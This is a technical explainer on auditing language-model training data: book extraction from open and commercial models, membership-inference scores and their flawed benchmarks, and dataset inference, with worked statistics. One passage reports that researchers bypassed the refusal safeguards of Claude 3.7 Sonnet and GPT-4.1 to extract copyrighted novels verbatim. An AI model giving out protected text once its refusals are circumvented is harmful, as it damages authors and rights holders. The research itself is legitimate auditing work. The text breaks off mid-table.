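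On random passages from Books3, the extraction rate for Llama 3.1 70B was about 0.6%, but extraction varied widely between books. Coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%, and 43% of the book lay in suffixes that the model would produce at least half the time. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff Richard Kadrey, was below 0.4% at every threshold of 1% or higher. The table gives coverage, in percent, for five other books at the 0.1% threshold. Meta trained all four Llama models on Books3.

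| Book | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Phi 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Winnie the Pooh* | 3.7 | 26.1 | 40.2 | 79.9 | 1.5 |
| *Ulysses* | 0.6 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 76.1 | 0.4 |
| *Things Fall Apart* | 1.1 | 4.7 | 6.8 | 32.0 | 1.7 |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 1.5 | 8.4 | 7.9 | 14.3 | 0.7 |
| *White Teeth* | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Each coverage measurement supplies 50 tokens of the real text, so high coverage doesn't by itself mean that the model can recite a book. The researchers therefore also gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue by beam search, 50 tokens at a time, using its own output as the next prompt. They intervened only to insert the next chapter heading whenever the model marked the end of the text. The model produced nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book, with a word-level similarity to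 the original of 0.992 out of 1.

### Books from production models

Companies that sell access to a model usually withhold its token probabilities, and a model trained as a chatbot tends not to simply continue a text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue verbatim. If the answer roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

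"Extracting books from production language models" sets a high bar for a match because the companies' training data was unknown. Its program finds stretches of identical words, joins stretches separated by gaps of a few words, and discards anything shorter than 100 words. By this measure, it recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The longest single match was 9,070 words, from Gemini. The models could not have produced that many matching words by chance, so they must have trained on the text in some form.

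*Harry Potter* was an extreme case, as most experiments across the eleven books in copyright recovered at most 10% of the text. GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* reused the book's characters and plot but contained no qualifying match. Its low figure for *Harry Potter* partly reflects refusals, because it stopped at the end of the first chapter. Each result comes from a single run, and settings differed between models, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the models by how much they memorized.

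As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four training cutoffs. Every model failed to continue its opening, but every model also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that is in Books3 and that the companies could easily have used. The opening test therefore can't distinguish between a book that a model wasn't trained on and one that it may have been trained on but can't reproduce. These results also don't independently confirm the measurements on open-weight models, because Cooper is an author of both sets of studies.

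### Why most training text stays out of reach

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) reports that Carlini and others found that memorization increases with model size, the number of times a text appears in training, and prompt length.

Repetition matters so much because a single exposure has a small effect. In the OLMo experiment, one exposure added 0.0221 nats per token, which multiplies the probability of a 50-token suffix by e^(50 × 0.0221), or about 3. A suffix that starts at 10⁻¹⁵ therefore rises only to 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Reaching the 0.1% threshold would take a gain of about 0.55 nats per token, 25 times as much. Famous books get many more exposures because copies and quotations of them appear all over the internet. But repetition isn't strictly necessary. Al Sahili and colleagues tested GPT-Neo 1.3B on a benchmark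 of passages that each appear only once in its training set, and the model still reproduced some of them verbatim.

That OLMo model had only about a billion weights, and larger models retain more. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) extracted 240 passages of *The Great Gatsby* from Llama 2 at 7 billion weights, 535 at 13 billion and 4,324 at 70 billion. But coverage of *Ulysses* was 1.6% in Llama 1 65B and 76.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, although the two models are almost equally large and come from the same company. Choices about the training mix and the removal of duplicates can matter as much as the number of weights.

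A longer prefix can also extract text that a short one doesn't. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token ones. An inspector who tries only short prefixes may miss most of what a model has memorized. Longer prefixes do not produce matches with text the model hasn't memorized. They extracted no original prose from the novel that postdated the model's training, and much of Coates's book could not be extracted at any prefix length.

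A failed extraction is therefore very weak evidence that a text was absent from the training data. In the greedy test on Wikipedia, extraction succeeded for 0.74% of passages the model was trained on and 0.04% of those it wasn't, so a success multiplies the odds that a passage was in the training data by about 18. A failure multiplies them by 0.9926/0.9996, or about 0.993.

Many failed extractions could in principle be stronger evidence than one. If 0.74% of trained passages are extractable, 5,000 of them should yield about 37 successes, so finding none would be suspicious in a model whose developer had declared the text as training data. But the inspector would need to know the expected rate for that particular model, and the results for *Ulysses* suggest that even a similar model from the same developer is a poor guide.

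### Which copy was the source

A successful extraction shows that the passage, or something very close to it, was in the training data, but not which document it came from. *Careless People*, a memoir about Facebook, came out in March 2025, after Meta had trained Llama 3.1. Yet Cooper and colleagues (2025) could extract a passage of it from Llama 3.1 70B with a probability of 2.8%, because the memoir opens with a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*. They also extracted Facebook posts by Mark Zuckerberg that the book quotes and newspapers had reprinted. An inspector who didn't recognize the quotations could have wrongly concluded that the model had trained on the memoir.

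Even when a model was certainly trained on a dataset, the text it produces may come from another source. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on Books3, which contains *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with British spellings, but the copy researchers generated with the model had American spellings. One line in its first chapter also matched editions printed before 2004, in which Hagrid returns a flying motorbike to Sirius, whereas the Books3 copy has later wording that omits Sirius. At least some of what the model memorized must therefore have come from another copy.

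These details suggest that an inspector could narrow down the source by favoring passages where copies differ in edition, typing errors or formatting. Running the same passages through other developers' models also helps. If only the model under test can reproduce a passage, it is less likely to have learned it from a popular quotation. The seven largest models in the book study all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, both of which contain lines widely quoted online.

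The amount of extracted text also matters. A few sentences could come from reviews or social media, which a developer may have declared as part of a web crawl. Near-complete coverage of a long novel makes that explanation hard to believe, and shows that the developer trained on most of the book's text. It still wouldn't prove that the developer used Books3, because the text could have come from any of several collections. Cooper and colleagues (2025) therefore limit their claims about models with undisclosed training data to the specific sequences they extract, rather than whole books or datasets. A document's owner can avoid the ambiguity only by acting before training, for example by inserting a random string (a canary) that no other source contains.

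## Scoring a single document

Extraction misses most training text, so an inspector checking whether a model was trained on one ordinary document usually has to rely on a membership score computed from the model's token probabilities. The common scores all depend on training having lowered the document's loss. They differ in how they adjust for documents whose loss would have been low even if the model hadn't trained on them.

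### The main scores

Let pₜ be the probability the model assigns to token t of a text x, given the tokens before it, and let ℓₜ = −ln pₜ be the loss on that token. The loss of the whole text, L(x), is the average of ℓₜ over its tokens, which is the negative average log-likelihood. The formulas for the loss, zlib, neighborhood, Min-K% and reference scores follow *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024). In every row except the last, a low value points to membership.

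| Score | Formula | What it corrects for |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | L(x) | Nothing |
| Zlib ratio | L(x) / zlib(x) | How well the text compresses |
| Neighborhood | L(x) − average loss of altered copies | How predictable similar wording is |
| Min-K% | Average of the highest K% of the ℓₜ | Easy tokens, which it leaves out |
| Min-K%++ | Average of the highest K% of (ℓₜ − hₜ)/σₜ | How uncertain the model is at each token |
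| Reference | L(x) − L_ref(x) | How predictable another model finds the text |
| LiRA | Probability density of L(x) if x is a member ÷ density if it is not | How the loss on this text varies between models |

Zlib is an ordinary compression program, and zlib(x) is the size of the compressed text. Repetitive text compresses well and is easy to predict, so dividing the average loss by the compressed size makes it look less suspicious. The compressed size grows with the length of a text while the average loss does not, so the ratio is comparable only between texts of similar length.

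Min-K% assumes that an unseen text is more likely to contain a few words to which the model assigns low probability. Suppose a member has five tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and a non-member has four tokens at 0.95 and one at 0.05. The member's token losses are 0.69, 0.92, 0.69, 0.92 and 0.69, an average of 0.78. The non-member has four losses of 0.05 and one of 3.00, an average of 0.64, so plain loss wrongly ranks the non-member as more likely to be a member. With K = 40, Min-K% averages the two highest losses, giving 0.92 for the member and 1.52 for the non-member, and so ranks the two texts correctly. It would fail if the member contained a rare surname that the model had not learned.

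Min-K%++ compares the loss on each token with the expected loss under the model's distribution at that position. The expected loss is the entropy, hₜ = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary, and σₜ is the standard deviation of the loss over the same distribution. A loss of 3 is unremarkable where almost any word could follow, but high where the model gave nearly all the probability to a different word. The inspector needs the whole distribution at each position for this score, not only the probability of the actual token.

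The reference score is the correction introduced earlier, and its weakness is that it depends on the choice of reference model. Duan and colleagues tried several public models and found that most worked poorly. A good reference model should have trained on similar text but not on the same documents, which is hard to arrange because developers collect much the same web pages.

LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, replaces the single reference model with many. The tester collects a pool of texts and trains each reference model (also called a shadow model) on a random half of it, so each text is in the training data of about half the models. This gives the tester two sets of losses for a given text, one from models that trained on it and one from models that did not. The tester fits a bell curve to each set and calculates how many times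 more likely the inspected model's loss is under the first curve than under the second. Suppose the losses average 2.48 with the text and 2.50 without it, a gap close to the one measured in the OLMo experiment, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.02. A loss of 2.47 then gives a ratio of e^((0.03² − 0.01²)/(2 × 0.02²)) = e, or about 2.7, which is weak evidence of membership.

### Differences of date and style

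By early 2024 several papers had reported AUCs above 0.7 for scores of this kind on large pretrained models. Duan and colleagues tested five of them, all those in the table except Min-K%++ and LiRA, on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public collection with an official test set, so the researchers could take members from the training set and non-members from the test set of the same source. No score reached an AUC of 0.6 on any source except the code site GitHub. Over the whole Pile, loss had an AUC of 0.513 on the largest model, and the reference score, which did best, had 0.558.

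They attributed the weak results partly to training models on a huge corpus with only about one pass through it. AUC rose when models made several passes over the same data. They also attributed the results to overlap between documents. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia non-member also appeared in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in a GitHub non-member.

Duan and colleagues then showed that the choice of non-members can itself produce a high AUC. When they kept only non-members with at most 20% overlap, the AUC of plain loss on biomedical papers rose from 0.506 to 0.780, with the same model and members. Replacing the Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 onward raised the best AUC from 0.579 to 0.796. The newer articles were harder for the model to predict because they covered new events in new words, so the score partly measured the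 articles' age.

Many of the earlier successes came from comparisons of this kind. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to tell members from non-members without running any model. On WikiMIA, they extracted the dates mentioned in each text and called it a member if the latest date was before 2023. This caught 52.3% of members at an FPR of 5%, while the best published membership score caught 43.2%. A classifier based only on which words occurred caught 94.7%. Such methods beat the published results on all eight benchmarks they examined, five of which are shown here.

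| Benchmark | Measure | Best membership score | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, adjacent months | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Matching the two groups afterwards did not remove the problem. Both groups in the Gutenberg benchmark contained only books first published between 1850 and 1910. But the site added the non-members after changing the header it puts on each book, and many could be identified just by a link ending in .html instead of .htm. The vocabulary of arXiv papers shifted even between February and March 2023, because GPT-4 came out in March.

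The scores may have detected membership, but these benchmarks could not show whether they did. Better benchmarks separate members from non-members at random. MIMIR, which Duan and colleagues released, uses the Pile's training and test sets. Das and colleagues also recommend DataComp-LM, a project whose models were trained on random samples from a much larger pool, provided the tester applies the same quality filter to the non-members as to the training data. An inspector can use the blind baseline to check proposed non-members. If a word-count classifier can separate them from the suspect texts, they are unsuitable for calibrating a score.

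### LiRA on language models

The near-chance results on Pythia could mean either that the scores were too crude or that a single document leaves too faint a trace. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running LiRA at a larger scale than anyone had before. They trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion weights, on web text from the public dataset C4. Each model trained on a random half of a fixed pool of up to 100 million texts, so members and non-members could not differ systematically in date or style.

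They used 128 reference models for each attack, since doubling the number to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. For models that made one pass over about 20 tokens per weight, a standard recipe, the results were:

| Weights (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its score never reached 0.7 under these conditions. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly the same score at every model size and could not fully explain the drop at 489 million weights. When they held the amount of training data fixed, LiRA consistently did better on larger models.

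Membership inference worked better overall when a model was trained on the same data more than once. For a model with 44 million weights, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the data and 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. For a model with 140 million weights, it reached 0.797 after ten passes. But the gain was mostly at high false-positive rates. The second pass brought no significant improvement at the low rates an accusation requires.

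Verdicts on individual texts were also unstable. LiRA correctly identified many members only about half the time, and a different random order of the training data could reverse the verdict. It did better on longer texts and on those the model had seen late in training. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for the 140-million-weight model, 287 were not members.

None of those 713 members was extractable in practice. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts to reproduce with 90% confidence. A membership score can therefore detect text that extraction misses, but it gives much weaker evidence for each text.

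Hayes and colleagues regard LiRA's performance as an upper bound on what scores that need less compute could achieve in the same setting. The bound doesn't hold for every model, and the OLMo experiment did better on single documents by using an exact twin as the reference. Today's large models have far more than a billion weights, which should strengthen the trace, but they often train on far more than 20 tokens per weight, which should weaken it. An inspector could not train 128 copies of a large commercial model to measure the net effect.

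### The scores of 2026

Researchers have continued to propose new scores and report better results. Whether those results are useful to an inspector depends first on where the non-members came from.

*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called ETD, which averages ℓₜ − 0.5hₜ over the first occurrence of each token in a text. ETD closely resembles Min-K%++, but it subtracts half the entropy and does not divide by σₜ. Its average AUC was 0.696 on WikiMIA and 0.628 on a similar benchmark built from Stack Exchange posts, but both benchmarks separate members from non-members by date. On MIMIR it averaged 0.600, and the GitHub results raised that average. With the largest Pythia model, ETD scored 0.865 on GitHub but 0.590 on Wikipedia and 0.551 on general web pages.

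Even the GitHub figure should be read with caution. Plain loss scored 0.831 there, compared with 0.678 when Duan and colleagues tested a Pythia model of the same size. Part of the gap may arise because their models were trained on a deduplicated Pile, but the non-members in the higher-scoring test may also have been filtered for low overlap with the training data.

The same doubt applies more strongly to *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026), which needs the weights. It measures how attention patterns change from layer to layer and how they respond to dropped or replaced words, then trains a classifier on texts whose membership is known. It reached an AUC of 0.996 on WikiMIA, where a classifier that ignores the model also does extremely well. On MIMIR it averaged between 0.83 and 0.87. But plain loss averaged about 0.69 in the same comparison, and it also scored about 0.69 on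 biomedical papers, where Duan and colleagues had found 0.50.

*AttenMIA* reports its most informative result on general web pages, where the new method scored 0.66 to 0.71 and plain loss scored 0.52 to 0.54, close to guessing. Running a word-count classifier on the same texts would show whether the method detects membership or only differences in content. A drawback for disguised weights is that reordering the attention heads changes the method's scores, because some of its features compare each head with the one in the same position in the next layer.

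Two other methods used members and non-members from the same datasets, but both looked for fine-tuning data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. It compares the log-probability of the correct token with its value in the model before fine-tuning, adds up the rises and the falls separately, and divides the first total by the second. With 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members from WikiText, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on the members for three passes, the method caught 66.3% of the members at an FPR of 1%. On a set of news articles it caught 82.6%, but only 1.5% when the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

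*Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's text output. It turns each document into four multiple-choice questions and counts the correct answers. It achieved an average AUC of 0.873 on six models fine-tuned on half of each of several new datasets. Its rule flags a document after two correct answers, which is far too lenient for an accusation, because a model guessing at random among four options would get at least two right 26% of the time. A model could also know the answers from another document that reports the same facts.

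The good results on clean comparisons therefore come from small datasets that were repeated several times in a model's training, often with the original model available as a reference. None of these four papers shows reliable detection at a low false-positive rate for a document that appeared once in a large pretraining corpus.

### Near neighbors of a member

Testing on random non-members can still make a membership test look more reliable than it is, because the texts most likely to cause a false accusation closely resemble a member. Rezaei and Liu (2022) studied this with image classifiers in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They took the images that a membership test had flagged most confidently and searched another public dataset for the most similar images of the same class, none of which the classifier had trained on.

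The tests flagged these neighbors more often than ordinary non-members. For one classifier, LiRA's false-positive rate was 0.034% on ordinary non-members and about 1.1% on the neighbors, a 32-fold increase. Across three classifiers, the increase ranged from 3-fold to 103-fold. A simpler test compares the model's loss on an image with the average loss of models that did not train on it. Its false-positive rate rose as much as 1,800-fold, from 0.003% to about 5%.

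Rezaei and Liu imagine an auditor in court who shows a judge a list of images that a developer supposedly used, along with a very low measured error rate. The developer responds with similar images that it could not have used, and the auditor's test flags many of those as well. Forensic science has had a comparable problem. Firearm examiners made false matches 0.02% of the time in studies that always included the correct gun among the options, but 1.5% of the time in a study that did not always include it.

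The evidence for text is mixed. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in member texts with tokens of similar meaning. At a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary non-members, plain loss flagged about 2.5% of these altered copies, and the reference score flagged between 4% and 8%. But automatic substitutions raise the loss by disturbing the phrasing, which a revised edition or a rewritten news report would not do. In the OLMo experiment, training on some scientific papers also made unused ones more predictable, which fits the finding on images.

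An inspector should therefore measure the false-positive rate on the closest non-members available, such as other articles by the same author on the same subject. Without that check, a high score may show only that the developer used the document or something very like it.

### What a flag is worth

Even an accurately measured false-positive rate does not give the probability that a flagged document is a member. That also depends on prevalence, the share of members among the documents tested:

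precision = (prevalence × TPR) / (prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR).

Suppose a test has a true positive rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 1%, and an inspector runs it on 10,000 documents, 5% of which are members. It flags 100 of the 500 members and 95 of the 9,500 non-members, so only 51% of the flagged documents are members. This share, the test's precision, would rise to 95% if half of the documents were members and fall to 2% if one in a thousand were.

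Real scores can be much weaker evidence than the score in this example. In the experiment by Hayes and colleagues, half of the texts in the pool were members, as were 713 of the 1,000 top-scoring texts, so a score in the top 1,000 multiplied the odds of membership by only about 2.5. If 5% of the pool had been members, the same multiplier would have given each top-scoring text about a 12% chance of being a member.

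To raise the probability of membership from 5% to 95%, the evidence has to multiply the odds by 361. A test with a TPR of 20% would need an FPR of 0.055% or lower, and an inspector would need at least 1,800 comparable non-members to measure a rate that low.

Prevalence depends on what the inspector is investigating. Before testing, a document the developer has declared is fairly likely to be a member, whereas one picked from the web because it might have been used is unlikely to be. Testing thousands of documents and reporting only the highest scores is especially risky, because some non-members will always score high.

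### When a verdict on one document is defensible

A finding that a single document was in the training data is defensible if the document scores higher than nearly all of a large set of non-members, including close neighbors, and if the ratio of true to false positive rates at that threshold is high enough to outweigh the prior odds against membership. The inspector must choose the document and the scoring method before seeing any results. The non-members must match the document in date, source and format. Because such a match may be impossible to arrange after training, some researchers have built tests on randomization instead.

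These conditions are most likely to hold when a developer fine-tuned all of a model's weights on a small dataset for several passes and the inspector has both the earlier model and some randomly withheld texts. A document that appeared many times in pretraining may also qualify, though extraction would often give clearer evidence. For an ordinary document that a model saw once, a high score is a reason to investigate further, such as by requesting the developer's records, while a low score is almost uninformative.

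*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that membership inference works on language models only when the tester has multiple documents to combine.

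## Testing a whole collection

Dataset inference pools the scores of many texts, so an inspector may be able to tell whether a developer trained on a collection even if they cannot tell whether it trained on a particular document in that collection.

Maini and colleagues (2021) used a linear classifier to show why pooling examples helps. Each input contains a useful signal and D coordinates of random noise. Training on m examples adds each one's noise to the weights, so the classifier is slightly more confident about those examples than about new ones. For one example, the extra confidence is about √(D/m) times the scatter caused by all the other examples, a ratio that shrinks toward zero as the training set grows. Averaging over the whole training set cuts the scatter by a factor of about √m, so the ratio no longer depends on m. With 900 noise coordinates and 50,000 examples, averaging raises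 the ratio from 0.13 to more than 20.

### The original test and its false positives

Real image classifiers are not linear, so Maini and colleagues measured confidence by adding random noise to an image in small steps until the predicted label changed. Training images tend to lie far from the boundary between classes, so changing their labels takes more noise. The researchers repeated this thirty times per image, and a small network trained on the owner's model combined the thirty distances into one score. They then compared the scores of the owner's private images with those of public images using a t-test, which divides the difference between the two averages by the variation expected by chance. Ten private images were usually enough to identify a stolen model at a false-positive rate of 5%, and fewer than 50 at 1%.

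The test's check for false positives was too easy, because the innocent model had trained on the same public images that the scoring network had learned to treat as public. In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, into random halves. They gave one half to the owner and trained an independent model on the other. With ten of the owner's images, the test flagged the independent model as stolen with a p-value of around 10⁻⁸, and revealing more images strengthened the false accusation. Neither a larger scoring network nor more varied training data for it fixed the problem. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) had reported the same problem a few months earlier and warned against using the test where an owner's data might not be unique.

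Szyller and colleagues also found a way to evade the test. They trained a model on the owner's images after altering each one to provoke a wrong answer, which teaches a classifier to withstand small changes to any image. The test no longer flagged the model (p = 0.15), but the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 86%.

### The language-model version, step by step

Maini and colleagues (2024) replaced the distances with membership scores computed from token probabilities. A claimant, such as a novelist, supplies a suspect set of published passages and a held-out set that the developer cannot have seen. Both sets must come from the same distribution, meaning they differ only as two random samples from one source would. A neutral arbiter then runs the test, which requires access to the model's loss on each text.

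The arbiter randomly divides each set into parts A and B and computes 52 scores for every text, many of which overlap. They include the loss, Min-K% and the zlib ratio, comparisons with copies of the text containing typos or synonyms, and comparisons with reference models that did not train on general web text. The arbiter then fits a linear model to the A parts, labeling suspect texts 0 and held-out texts 1, to learn how much weight to give each score for this kind of text. The weights have to be learned because a score that works on one kind of text can fail on another. The comparison with synonym copies worked well on philosophy papers but did worse than guessing on medical abstracts.

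The linear model combines the 52 scores of each B text into a single number, and a one-sided t-test checks whether the suspect texts average closer to 0 than the held-out texts. Suppose the suspect texts average 0.47, the held-out texts average 0.53, and the standard deviation within each set is 0.3. With 100 texts in each set, the t-statistic is 0.06/(0.3 × √(2/100)), or 1.4, and the p-value is about 0.08. With 1,000 texts in each set, the t-statistic is 4.5 and the p-value is about four in a million.

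The B texts have to be separate from the A texts because a linear model with 52 weights can always find some difference between two sets of texts. If the scores were 52 unrelated columns of random numbers, the best fit to 2,000 texts would separate those same texts with a t-statistic of about 7, or a p-value below one in a billion. The apparent difference would vanish on new texts.

The arbiter repeats the procedure with ten random divisions into A and B and combines the ten p-values as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀).

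### Results on the Pile

Maini and colleagues applied the test to Pythia models. For each of the Pile's 20 sources, they used training texts as the suspect set and validation texts, which the models never trained on, as the held-out set. With 1,000 texts per set and the 12-billion-weight model, the combined p-value was below 0.1 for every source, and often below 10⁻³⁰. For more than half of the sources, about 100 texts were enough. The test was more sensitive on larger models and on models trained on data with duplicates left in.

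The researchers checked for false positives by splitting each validation set in two and treating one half as the suspect set. All 20 combined p-values were above 0.1. This provides limited reassurance because ten individual p-values of 0.02 would combine to 0.18, which is also above 0.1. A test with a false-positive rate of 14% would also have a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 20 attempts. The result supports the method under ideal conditions, but an inspector preparing an accusation would need many more trials to establish a false-positive rate of 1%.

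### The OLMo 2 twin experiment

The Pile results show that pooling can work, but not how much each training document contributes. Banaei and colleagues measured that directly in an experiment on OLMo. They re-ran its mid-training stage, which came after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. A random seed fixes the order of the data in that stage, so they could start from the same checkpoint as the Allen Institute's own run (the twin) and feed in the same text in the same order, except where they inserted their documents.

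The researchers took most of their documents from arXiv, Wikipedia and StackExchange. To match the pairs before the coin flips, they grouped documents from each source by length, sorted them by how well the starting checkpoint predicted them, and paired adjacent documents. There were 7,814 pairs, and the inserted text made up 0.135% of the tokens in the stage. They first checked the documents that were supposed to be new to the model by searching all 8.3 tebibytes of its earlier and later training data for shared passages of 40 words or more, and replaced 156 documents that had them.

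For each document, they calculated a gain, its log-likelihood under the new model minus its log-likelihood under the twin. They then subtracted the held-out partner's gain from the inserted document's. Suppose an inserted paper scores −2.300 under the twin and −2.235 under the new model, while its partner scores −2.310 and −2.268. The gains are 0.065 and 0.042, so the difference attributed to training on the paper is 0.023 nats per token. Subtracting the twin's score removes most of the effect of the paper's own predictability, and subtracting the partner's gain removes the effect of having trained on other, similar papers.

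Across the 4,832 pairs, the inserted document's gain exceeded the held-out document's by an average of 0.0221 nats per token, and it was larger in 85.4% of them. A coin flip had decided which document in each pair was inserted, so if training had no effect, each difference was equally likely to be positive or negative. The researchers therefore flipped the signs of the differences at random and recomputed the average 100,000 times. None of these averages reached the real one, which was 40 standard deviations from zero.

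The 3.8% detection rate for single documents, at a 1% false-positive rate, comes from applying one threshold to every type of document. With a separate threshold for each group of documents, the test caught 52% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers.

Scoring more of each document helped only up to a point. For arXiv papers, scoring 4,096 tokens instead of 16 raised AUC from 0.587 to 0.726, but scoring the rest of the paper added almost nothing. At that length, most of the uncertainty came from differences between papers, which only more papers can average out. Comparing the mean score of ten members with that of ten non-members, drawn from all the sources, raised AUC from 0.767 to 0.949. With twenty of each, AUC reached 0.990.

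### How many texts a test needs

The number of pairs needed for a collection depends on d, the average difference within a pair divided by its standard deviation. The test statistic for n pairs is centered on d√n, which must reach about 2.49 for 80% power at a false-positive rate of 5%. That figure is the sum of 1.645, which the statistic exceeds only 5% of the time by chance, and the further 0.842 needed to exceed 1.645 in 80% of trials when training did occur. So

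n = ((1.645 + 0.842)/d)².

With the exact twin as the reference model, d is 0.71 and n is 13 pairs. When the researchers drew sets of 13 pairs from their own data, the test detected training in 81% of the sets. With the published checkpoint as the reference model, d falls to 0.27 and n rises to about 85. Banaei and colleagues give 87 because they used the unrounded d.

For stricter false-positive rates, 1.645 becomes 2.326 (for 1%) or 3.090 (for 0.1%). The last three columns of this table show the formula's results for the values of d in the experiment. The bottom row is for versions of the new model and the twin after post-training, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

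| Reference model | d | Pairs at 5% FPR | Pairs at 1% FPR | Pairs at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact twin | 0.71 | 13 | 20 | 31 |
| Retrained with another seed | 0.68 | 14 | 22 | 34 |
| Published checkpoint | 0.27 | 85 | 138 | 213 |
| Exact twin, after post-training | 0.55 | 21 | 34 | 52 |

An FPR of 0.1% therefore requires only about two and a half times as many pairs as an FPR of 5%. Using a poor reference model requires more than six times as many pairs.

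These are best-case numbers. The retrained reference used exactly the same data as the twin, a match few outsiders could reproduce. Each inserted document also began at the start of a training window, where it is probably easier to detect. The formula assumes that the developer used the entire collection. If the developer used a random half, the average difference would halve and the inspector would need at least four times as many pairs.

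### Repetition, forgetting and post-training

Some arXiv papers appeared in the training data more than once. The average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, reaching 0.7258 nats per token at 32 copies. The table shows the first four steps.

| Copies in training | Effect (nats per token) | d | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.61 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.88 | 14% |
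| 4 | 0.0802 | 1.50 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 2.21 | 79% |

Most individual papers become detectable somewhere between four and eight copies. The detection rates are rough because each step beyond one copy had only about 100 pairs, so one or two held-out papers set the threshold. An inspector testing a collection needs far fewer texts if those texts are widely copied.

Documents inserted early in the stage left about as strong a trace in the finished model as those inserted late, even though the early ones had faded much more. In checkpoints saved every 1,000 updates, documents inserted before update 4,000 had an average effect of 0.0843 at their peak and kept 21% of it, while those inserted after update 20,000 peaked at 0.0217 and kept 82%, leaving about 0.018 in both cases. Early documents had a larger initial effect because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was higher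 at the start and fell steadily to zero. In this run, that larger effect offset the greater fading, but on a different schedule, early data could be much harder to detect than late data. The experiment also did not insert anything into the 4 trillion tokens of pretraining that came before this stage.

The researchers also put the new model and the twin through the Allen Institute's full post-training recipe. The average effect fell from 0.0221 to 0.0155 after fine-tuning on example answers, then recovered to 0.0199 after training on preferences between pairs of answers. After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, it was 0.0196, or 89% of the original. AUC for single documents fell more, from 0.767 to 0.697, because the effect became more variable relative to its size.

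Post-training also changed which documents carried the signal. The correlation between pairs' differences before and after post-training was only 0.32, so an inspector cannot assume that the documents that score highest under a base model will also score highest under the assistant built from it. These figures also rely on a twin that went through identical post-training, so they don't show what an inspector could detect with only the original checkpoint as a reference.

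### When the comparison texts differ

These sample sizes all apply when membership is the only difference between the held-out texts and the suspect texts. Otherwise, dataset inference can fail completely, and adding more texts makes the failure worse.

Maini and colleagues (2024) showed how a single score can mislead. They compared Wikipedia text from the Pile's validation set with Wikipedia articles written after 2023. Pythia had trained on neither, yet Min-K% ranked the older text as more likely to be training data, with an AUC of 0.7. On training and validation text from the Pile's Wikipedia section, its AUC was close to 0.5. Min-K% was detecting the age of the text rather than membership, and averaging it over a whole collection would have led to a confident but false conclusion that Pythia had trained on the older text.

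A close reference model does not remove the problem, because training on some documents also makes similar ones more predictable. In the OLMo experiment, about 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv. Documents that neither model had trained on nevertheless became more likely under the new model, by amounts that depended on their source:

| Source of unused documents | Average gain (nats per token) |
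|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.0421 |
| Wikipedia | 0.0107 |
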